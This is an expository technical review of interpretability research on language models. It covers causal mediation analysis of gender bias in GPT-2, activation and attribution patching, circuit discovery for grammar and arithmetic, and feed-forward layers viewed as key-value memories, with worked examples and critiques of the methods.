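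Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" rises to 4.2% and "she" falls to 20%. The ratio is then 0.21, and the neuron's indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. For the direct effect, they run the man sentence with neuron 200 held at its nurse value. If *y* is then 13.0 instead of 13.1, the direct effect is about 91.9. Almost all of the change from "nurse" to "man" would reach the output by routes other than neuron 200.

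Researchers now call this operation activation patching. Unlike the deletion experiments, it sets the neuron to a value the model computes for a real sentence, although the resulting combination of one "man" neuron and 767 "nurse" neurons may not occur for any sentence.

### Total effects by model size

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues extended an existing list of sentence openings to 17, including "The ... said that" and "The ... cried because". They filled in each opening with each of 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman".

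The attention-head experiments used WinoBias and Winogender, a smaller dataset of the same kind. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and *y* is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The mediator is a head's set of attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

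| Model | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The effects in the randomly initialized network are small, so most of the effect comes from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The two pronoun datasets mostly support this, but on the professions dataset only the largest model has a clearly larger effect.

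The pronoun figures also come from filtered data. The researchers dropped every example with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 WinoBias examples. Without the filter, its total effect fell from 0.249 to 0.115, and the distilled model's fell from 0.118 to 0.012. Larger models still had larger effects, but the effect sizes in the table are for the examples on which the models were most biased.

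### What the ratio measures

The total effect is unstable because calculating it involves dividing one small probability by another. If the model had given "he" a probability of 1% instead of 3.1% after "The nurse said that", the total effect would have been about 290 instead of 92.6. The template also matters. When Vig and colleagues put "man" into each of their 17 templates, "he" was between 3 and 55 times as probable as "she".

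The total effect also includes ordinary grammar. An unbiased model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "man". With the figures above, its total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. GPT-2 small's average for stereotypically male professions is 15.2, not far above that, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is bias. Its average for stereotypically female professions is 129.4, which ordinary grammar cannot easily explain.

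Pearl had used differences, and noted that ratios would also work. Vig and colleagues chose a proportional measure because *y* varied so much between examples, and repeated their main analyses with three other measures. One was the difference between the two probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. With this measure, the total effect on filtered WinoBias still grew with model size, from 0.045 to 0.205. Effects were less concentrated in a few components, but the same components stood out. The findings about where the effect lies are therefore more reliable than any single estimate of its size.

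### A few heads in the middle layers

The researchers patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on WinoBias. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest, and this pattern did not appear in a random network.

They then searched for the smallest group of heads with the same effect as all 144 patched together. Their greedy search started with the head with the largest indirect effect, then repeatedly added the head that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0). The distilled, small, medium and large models needed 6% to 8% of their heads on WinoBias and 4% to 5% on Winogender.

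Many of the other 134 heads lower the effect when patched. The figure for all 144 is therefore a net result, and a search that picks the most helpful heads first can reach it before adding the rest.

The three heads with the strongest effects attended to different parts of the nurse and farmer sentence. Head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 in the same layer to the words just after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other person. An earlier study had linked head 10 to working out whom a pronoun refers to, based on its attention patterns alone. The patching experiment showed that changing this head's attention weights changes the model's continuation.

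### Neurons in the embedding and first layer

The researchers compared layers using the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest indirect effects. In GPT-2, these effects were strongest in the embedding and first layer, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all of them, and 57% of that group came from the embedding and first layer.

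The locations differ partly because the tasks differ. In the profession prompts, the bias comes from the word "nurse" itself, whose embedding already differs from that of "man". In WinoBias, the model has to connect a pronoun with one of two people earlier in the sentence, which requires attention.

The neuron result is also specific to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues tested five other transformers, and none had the same peak in the embedding followed by a rapid fall. In most of them, the effects declined gradually from layer to layer, and in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third of the layers. The concentration of effects in a few attention heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that can predict text from left to right. BERT-type models have no standard method for scoring a two-word continuation, and their results depended on the method the researchers used.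 Across six scoring schemes, the total effect for the larger BERT on WinoBias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

### Are the effects synergistic?

The abstract describes gender bias effects as "synergistic", meaning that components amplify or repress one another. To test this, the researchers added up the indirect effects of patching each component alone and compared the sum with the effect of patching all of them at once.

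For attention heads, the two figures differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. The word "synergistic" fits only the neurons, for which the gap was huge:

| Professions data | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons patched separately, effects added | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| All neurons patched together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

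The joint effect equals the total effect by definition, because replacing every number at "nurse" with the corresponding number for "man" amounts to changing the word.

Part of this gap probably comes from the ratio and not from neurons working together. The model turns its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so contributions that add up in the scores multiply in *y*. If 100 neurons each raised *y* by 4%, whatever the others did, their separate effects would add up to 4, but their joint effect would be about 49.5, because *y* would be multiplied by 1.04 a hundred times. The effects on WinoBias are so small that adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer, which may be one reason the heads look independent. Comparing effects on the scores themselves would show how much real interaction remains.

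The abstract also calls the effects "decomposable", because the direct and indirect effects of the heads add up to roughly the total effect. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model. It requires that patching a head changes *y* by the same amount whether the sentence contains "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues checked this for every head and example. A linear fit had a slope of 1.04 but left 22% of the variation unexplained, so the condition holds better on average than in individual cases. In every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, more of the effect passed through the heads than around them.

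### Short prompts and two genders

NeurIPS published the reviews of a shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). One reviewer objected that the prompts stop at "said that" or "because", so the study measures the associations of a single word and might not generalise to more complex sentences. Another wanted the paper to state the assumptions behind mediation analysis, such as that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. That assumption matters most when researchers can only observe and cannot intervene. In the longer article, Vig and colleagues reply that they can compute the outcome for the same sentence under any intervention.

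The same reviewer asked what the intervention would be for a property with twenty possible values, such as a text's topic. Vig and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since their datasets include only two genders. They tried a neutral version, replacing the profession with "person" and measuring the probability of "they". The total effects were small and consistent, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four smaller models, and the indirect effects were spread evenly over the layers. They took this as a sign that GPT-2 has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But they couldn't distinguish the singular "they" from the plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", for example, "they" may refer to other people.

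### Subject-verb agreement

Grammatical number suits the method better, because English verbs in the present tense really do have two forms to choose from. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, a group that included Belinkov, used prompts with six sentence structures and 300 prompts for each. Their *y* is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and the intervention switches the subject between singular and plural. The total effect works out as

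total effect = 1 / (*y*(singular) · *y*(plural)) − 1

If the correct verb form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one for both subjects, each *y* is 0.02 and the total effect is 2,499. In GPT-2, the total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject, as in "The athlete confuses". Random networks scored close to zero. Larger models did not have larger effects, although they choose the correct form more often. An adverb between the subject and verb increased the effect, possibly because it signals that a verb is coming. A phrase containing another noun, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", reduced it.

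When the verb came straight after the subject, the indirect effects of neurons grew with each layer up to the top. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of them active only when subject and verb are adjacent.

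GPT-2's architecture may account for part of the difference. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final state. If the patched neurons are those at the subject, as they are at the profession in the gender study, then in "The athlete" they feed directly into the prediction. In "The mother behind the cars", the top layer's state at "mother" cannot affect the prediction, because no later attention layer remains to carry it to the last token, so the effect would fall to zero whatever mechanism the model uses. The peak in the upper-middle layers still shows roughly where attention carries information about the subject's number to later tokens.

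The researchers also compared the most influential 5% of neurons across sentence structures. In GPT-2 medium, the overlap at layer 21 of 24 resembled a linguist's ranking of how similar the structures are. Unlike in the gender study, patching attention heads gave no consistent result. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the question of whether sentence structures share attention heads as largely unexplored.

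### Which units to intervene on

Activation patching has since become a standard tool, and papers such as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examine how to use it. Other researchers adapted it to trace where a model stores facts and to find circuits. Aaron Mueller, joint first author of the agreement study, later led a survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), with Belinkov as last author. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising this kind of intervention, which a few earlier studies had tried on single neurons or layers. They sort the field by the unit that researchers intervene on, because they believe the unit largely determines what a study can find.

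| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | Quick to test them all | Holds many concepts at once |
| Attention head | 144 | Shows how information moves between words | Often has several roles |
| Neuron | 9,216 | Small, and part of the model itself | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
| Direction | Unlimited | Can match one concept closely | Researchers must train something to find it |

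A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. Researchers have to learn these weights, for example with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, because they are not part of the model. The learned direction may be one that the model doesn't use.

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of analysis to suit the study's purpose. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough to locate or edit a behaviour. To test a specific hypothesis about the model's method, they recommend searching for a combination of directions that behaves as the hypothesis predicts. For studies without a hypothesis, they suggest starting from sparse autoencoder features, which are easier for people to interpret. Their survey cites a comparison in which removing such features reduced bias much more effectively than removing neurons. This suggests that the neurons in the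 gender study helped to locate bias but were not the best unit for correcting it.

Cost also limits the choice. Testing every neuron in GPT-2 small separately, including the embedding, on all 2,873 profession prompts takes about 29 million runs, and larger models have more neurons and take longer to run. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates every neuron's effect from two passes forwards through the model, one for the original values and one for the patched values, and one pass backwards:

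estimated effect = (slope of the output with respect to the neuron) × (patched value − original value)

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values, so it can be wrong where the model is highly nonlinear.

The choice of replacement value matters as much as the choice of unit to replace. Patching from a matched sentence, such as "The keys" for "The key", finds only neurons that respond to that contrast and misses others that matter for the task. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average finds any neuron that affects the output, including those with no general role in the task. In Mueller and colleagues' example, switching off a neuron that detects the word "dog" could make "is" less probable after "The dog", though the neuron plays no general role in agreement. When a researcher disables one attention head, others can also compensate, so a head that matters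 in normal use may appear to have little effect.

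## Circuits for arithmetic and grammar

Ranking heads and neurons by their effects shows which ones matter for a task, but not which pass information to which, or whether they could do the task without the rest of the model. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small connected part of the model that leads from the input to the output and reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

### From a ranking to a connected circuit

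*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a transformer as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each has a connection, or edge, to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Patching them all takes one run per edge, so most researchers estimate the effects of patching with attribution patching, which uses the slope of the model's score.

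This estimate fails where the slope is flat, because an edge can then seem unimportant even if a larger change in its value would alter the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over five points between the original and the altered input.

Taking the edges with the highest scores can leave a head with no connection to the input. The researchers instead start from the output, repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, and then remove any part without a path from the input. On subject-verb agreement, this last step removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits found by ordinary attribution patching. The other methods did not have this problem because they gave a high score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first feed-forward layer.

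The test of a circuit is its faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but along every edge outside the circuit she substitutes the values from "The key on the cabinet". Let *m* measure the behaviour, here the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Then

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(*N*) is the full model's score, *m*(*C*) the circuit's, and *m*(∅) the score of an empty circuit, in which every edge carries values from the altered sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 0.6, the empty circuit −0.4 and the circuit 0.5. Then *f* is 0.9/1.0, or 0.9, so the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. A value above 1 is possible if the circuit omits components that work against the right answer.

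The gender study patched a chosen group of heads and left the rest unchanged. This procedure instead keeps the chosen group at its normal values and changes everything else, which tests whether the group is sufficient.

### Where a model works out a sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used mediation analysis to study how models answer questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on two questions with different numbers, copied the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at one token from the first run into the second, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the first question's answer.

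Three places stood out: the first feed-forward layer at the tokens for the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the feed-forward layers around layer 20 at the last token. Stolfo and colleagues hypothesised that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the late feed-forward layers compute the result.

The late layers might have represented the two numbers rather than the result. To test this, the researchers paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that represents the result should not affect the output, because the result is 32 in both questions, but patching one that represents the numbers still should. The late feed-forward layers' share of the total feed-forward effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. The drop was similar in three other models.

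The size of the drop depends partly on the measure, which averages the relative rise in one answer's probability and the relative fall in the other's. If the two answers are the same, with probability *p* before patching and *p\** after, the measure equals (*p\** − *p*)² / (2 · *p* · *p\**). Squaring shrinks small effects more than large ones, so 4.4% may understate what the late layers still contribute.

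The pattern was also fairly specific to arithmetic. The late layers' share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the question, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. At layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons for sums written in digits were also among the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was 9% to 10%, the level expected by chance.

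### A bag of heuristics

In the Technion study *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, including Belinkov, examined how the late layers produce the answer. They studied four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations, when they replaced everything outside it with average values. Besides the feed-forward layers, it needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three of the heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. Linear probes could recover the answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

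In these later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt, many showed simple patterns:

| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | first number is even |
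| Digit pattern | a number or the result contains certain digits | result has 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | the two numbers are equal | 73 − 73 |
| Several results | a division has one of a few unrelated results | result is 4, 5 or 7 |

The first three examples all apply to 226 − 68, which is 158. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 also adds a vector that raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers.

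To classify a neuron, the researchers listed the prompts that fit a rule and took the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. They assigned the neuron to the rule if the two lists shared at least 60% of their prompts. For example, 301 subtraction prompts have two identical operands, so at least 181 of the neuron's 301 strongest prompts had to be among them. For neurons that promote answers directly, they ranked prompts by how much the neuron promoted the correct answer. The procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

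That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that fired at random would match that rule at about 50%. The researchers also tried many rules, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number and for the result. Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence.

In the first such test, they set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In the second, they removed neurons for each prompt, drawn from all the rules that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public snapshots from its training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage tested.

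Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron raises the right answer's score a little, and together they usually make it the highest-scoring answer. They argue that the mechanism is not an algorithm, because a general method such as column addition would work for every sum, while Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. That depends partly on how one defines an algorithm, since narrowing down an answer by its range and digits is also a procedure. The mechanism isn't memorisation of individual answers either, because each neuron responds to a whole class of prompts.

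Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, though the researchers had expected too few matching neurons to cause the errors. The neurons on the failed prompts gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The findings may also depend on how models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats each number up to 999 as one token, so it can't easily add digit by digit as people do.

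An arithmetic circuit can help predict where a model will fail. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models that did not use their circuit for numerals on a verbal version of a problem almost always got it wrong, though using the circuit did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Position in the sentence

Most automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), another Technion-led study, identifies two errors this causes. If an edge scores +5 at one token and −5 at another, its total is 0 and the method discards it. If an edge scores 1 at each of ten tokens, its total of 10 ranks it above an edge that scores 8 at the one token where the task is decided.

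They measured both errors in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Rankings that do and do not allow scores to cancel across positions differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings by the same method on different samples differed on only 3.9%. The corresponding figures for overestimated edges were 17.5% and 3.6%.

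Their method scores each edge separately at every token and adds the attention edges that link one token to another. Sentences vary in length, so the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another. The researchers therefore divide sentences into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can define these spans, and it does so better when given information about which tokens most influence the model under study.

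On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year, the new circuits were as faithful as the old ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also smaller for a given faithfulness on the Mary and John prompts and on WinoBias. Haklay and colleagues mainly measured faithfulness by how often the circuit and the full model predicted the same next token, so their scores are not comparable with *f*. The spans must come in the same order in every sentence, so prompts that begin "When John and Mary" needed a separate circuit.

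### Grammar and other uses of language

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses circuits to test an idea from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists argue that the brain has a network that responds to language but not to mathematics or reasoning about other people. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason or convey facts).

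The researchers chose five formal tasks, including subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks included naming capitals, keeping track of which object is in which box, and the task with Mary and John. For each task and each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, the circuits for agreement had 0.71% of the model's edges, and those for remembering the colours of objects had 3.00%.

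They compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Cross-task faithfulness is how faithful one task's circuit is to the full model on another task. The two measures can diverge, as the 2024 study found in GPT-2 small. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming the category of an object had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of 0.2 on the category task.

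| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for formal tasks overlap with each other only slightly more than they overlap with circuits for functional tasks, so the models have no single grammar region. Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups better. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, and the grouping was clearer for circuits made of whole nodes or single neurons. But one grammar circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task (median 0.11). This is weak evidence for a shared grammar mechanism, and the threshold of 0.85 might affect the result.

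Much of the overlap came from the feed-forward layers, all of which were in every circuit. Removing the connections that all the circuits shared at least halved the size of each circuit, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Prompt wording and rival circuits

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from a few templates, so the circuit may depend on the wording as much as on the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied the method of Haklay and colleagues to models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and found that rewording an instruction changed the circuit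 about as much as using a different sample of data.

Different circuits can still perform the same task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that recovered 83% of the behaviour on its original template and 81% to 88% on most altered versions. The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, a small change that also shifted where Finlayson and colleagues found agreement effects.

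Faithfulness doesn't identify a unique circuit either. Méloux and colleagues' network, in which either of two neurons suffices, is a minimal example, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with few edges in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and showed that they were interchangeable, whereas those in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were more common when the model's answer was uncertain. The same paper reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from other prompts gave completely different results for the same neurons, so faithfulness depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit.

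Most of this evidence comes from small models and short prompts with a one-token answer. Hanna and colleagues chose models with 2 to 8 billion parameters because existing methods needed too much memory and computation for larger ones. Nikankin and colleagues repeated their arithmetic analysis on Llama 3 70B and got similar results. However, a circuit for a single subtraction may explain little about how a model solves a problem over many written steps.

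## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that every neuron in a feed-forward layer detects a pattern in the text and then raises the scores of certain words. The arithmetic neurons in the Technion study, published four years later, work in much the same way. When this Tel Aviv work appeared, most research on transformers dealt with attention, although attention holds only a third of a typical transformer's weights. If an internal state has *d* numbers, an attention layer has about 4*d*² weights and a feed-forward layer about 8*d*².

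### From a layer to a memory

Leaving out a constant term, a feed-forward layer computes

*FF*(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the internal state of one token, *K* and *V* are matrices of learned weights, and *f* turns negative numbers into zero. Row *i* of *K* is the key vector *k_i* of neuron *i*, and row *i* of *V* is its value vector *v_i*. Multiplying *x* by *K*ᵀ gives the dot product of *x* with every key, so the same formula can be a sum over neurons:

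*FF*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x* · *k_i*) · *v_i*

Geva and colleagues call *f*(*x* · *k_i*) the memory coefficient. When the state closely matches a key, the coefficient is large and the layer adds a large multiple of the corresponding value to the residual stream.

This is almost the formula of a neural memory, a component that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2015. A neural memory also compares its input with keys and adds up values. Unlike a feed-forward layer, it computes the coefficients with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each dot product by the sum of all the exponentials, so the coefficients add up to 1.

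A toy layer with invented numbers shows the difference. The model has read "They talked for a", and the state at "a" is *x* = (2, 1).

| Memory | Key | Dot product with *x* | Coefficient | Value | Word the value favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | while |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | moment |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1) | moment |

The layer's output is 2 · (1, 0) + 2 · (0, 1) = (2, 2). With a softmax, the three coefficients would be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and they would always add up to 1, however well the state matched the keys. Without a softmax, a layer can add many values with large coefficients at once, or none at all.

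Each word's score is the dot product of the output with that word's row in the output word matrix. If the rows are (3, 0) for "while", (0, 3) for "moment" and (2, 2) for "minute", then "while" and "moment" each score 6 and "minute" scores 8. So the layer as a whole favours a word that is not the top word for any of its memories.

### What makes a key fire

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons with one key per neuron, for a total of 65,536 keys, and they picked 10 keys at random from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients.

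Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 prefixes shared. They labeled each pattern as shallow (such as a recurring word) or semantic (such as a recurring topic). They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes.

One key in layer 5 illustrates the labels. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", which is a verb in some ("The first player would press") and means journalists in others ("At the post-match press"). The annotator recorded the word itself as a shallow pattern and news as a semantic pattern, which also covered a prefix ending in "news". Three prefixes fitted neither pattern.

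Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 16, for example, fired on passages that were all about television programmes but shared no wording. Probes had found a similar order in BERT, and in both cases it is a tendency with many exceptions.

In a second test, which did not rely on human judgement, the researchers took 1,600 keys and the 50 prefixes that activated each key most strongly. They deleted the first word, the last word or a random word from each prefix and measured the change in the key's coefficient. Deleting the last word changed the coefficient most, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers, which is consistent with keys there depending less on a particular final word.

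### What a value promotes

The researchers also turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, by multiplying it by the output word matrix *E* and applying a softmax:

*p_i* = softmax(*v_i* · *E*)

The probabilities themselves mean little because the model first scales each value by its coefficient, but scaling by a positive number does not change the order of the words. Projecting values onto the vocabulary assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, an assumption that Geva and colleagues call naive. Researchers have since projected other weights onto the vocabulary.

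If a layer is a memory of what usually comes next, a value's top word should match the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activates its key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat, since a few common words make up a large share of any text. Comparing each value with the next word for a different key would have been a stricter test. The researchers also examined more closely the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes continued with the value's top word. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and 92% of its key's strongest prefixes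 continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". For some others, the share was 4%.

The keys did look like pattern detectors, but for most neurons there was little evidence that the value predicts what follows the pattern.

### How the memories combine

On 4,000 prefixes not seen in training, between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories were active at once. In every layer, the layer's top word matched none of its memories' top words in at least about 68% of cases. When a memory's top word did match its layer's, 60% of the next words were very common ones such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that single memories may store the most frequent patterns directly.

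The layers combine in a similar way. About a third of the model's final predictions were already the top-ranked word in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. At each later layer, the top word usually stayed the same, even though the feed-forward layer on its own ranked a different word first. When the top word did change, the new one was usually a third word, a compromise between the two, and rarely the one the feed-forward layer ranked first.

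To explain this, the researchers conjectured that a feed-forward layer might act as a "veto", lowering the leading word's probability so that another candidate overtakes it.

### Promotion instead of a veto

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, including Goldberg, tested this conjecture in a 2022 sequel, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They studied the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2, beginning with the values.

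For each of 10 value vectors per layer, graduate students examined the 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for concepts that at least four of the tokens shared. One value vector in GPT-2, for example, gives high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". This time the researchers included a control by having the students also label random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones.

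| Vectors projected onto the vocabulary | Tokens that fit a concept, Wikipedia model | Tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs, not counting common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The difference in meaning is larger than the first two rows suggest. The students put names in a separate category because they are so common in the Wikipedia model's vocabulary, and names were the only kind of concept they found in that model's random vectors. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors fit a semantic concept, compared with 4% of those from random vectors.

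Values expressed concepts in every layer, including the lower layers, where they had not matched the next word in the 2020 study. Geva and colleagues conclude that a value stands for a general concept and does not usually predict one specific word. This makes the 3.5% agreement less of a problem, because a value can represent food and drink even if its top word never comes next. The last row is harder to reconcile with this idea, since later layers receive the sum of the values, not the separate vectors. The researchers acknowledge that combinations of values may have meanings that no single value has.

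To see how values change the leading word, consider what one of them does to the score of a word *w*. If *e_w* is the word's row in the output word matrix and *m* the neuron's coefficient, the value adds *m* · (*e_w* · *v*) to the score, which multiplies the word's probability by a factor of

exp(*m* · (*e_w* · *v*))

before the softmax rescales all the probabilities. A leading word can therefore lose in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "coffee" scores 5.0 and "tea" 4.5. A veto would lower "coffee" to 4.0. Under promotion, the layer might add 0.1 to "coffee" and 1.3 to "tea", so "tea" takes the lead although nothing has pushed "coffee" down.

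The researchers ran 2,000 sentences through both models, using a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers. They looked at when a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good, and when a layer made the leading word drop back. In each case, they took the 10 neurons with the largest updates and recorded how much each added to the word's score.

| Model | Event | Highest of the ten | Average | Lowest of the ten |
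|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | Word takes the lead for good | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model | Leading word drops back | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | Word takes the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Leading word drops back | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Words that dropped in rank had average scores close to zero, so the strongest neurons were not pushing them down overall, while a few neurons strongly promoted the words that rose to the top. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers mainly promote words, and that words fall in rank because others overtake them.

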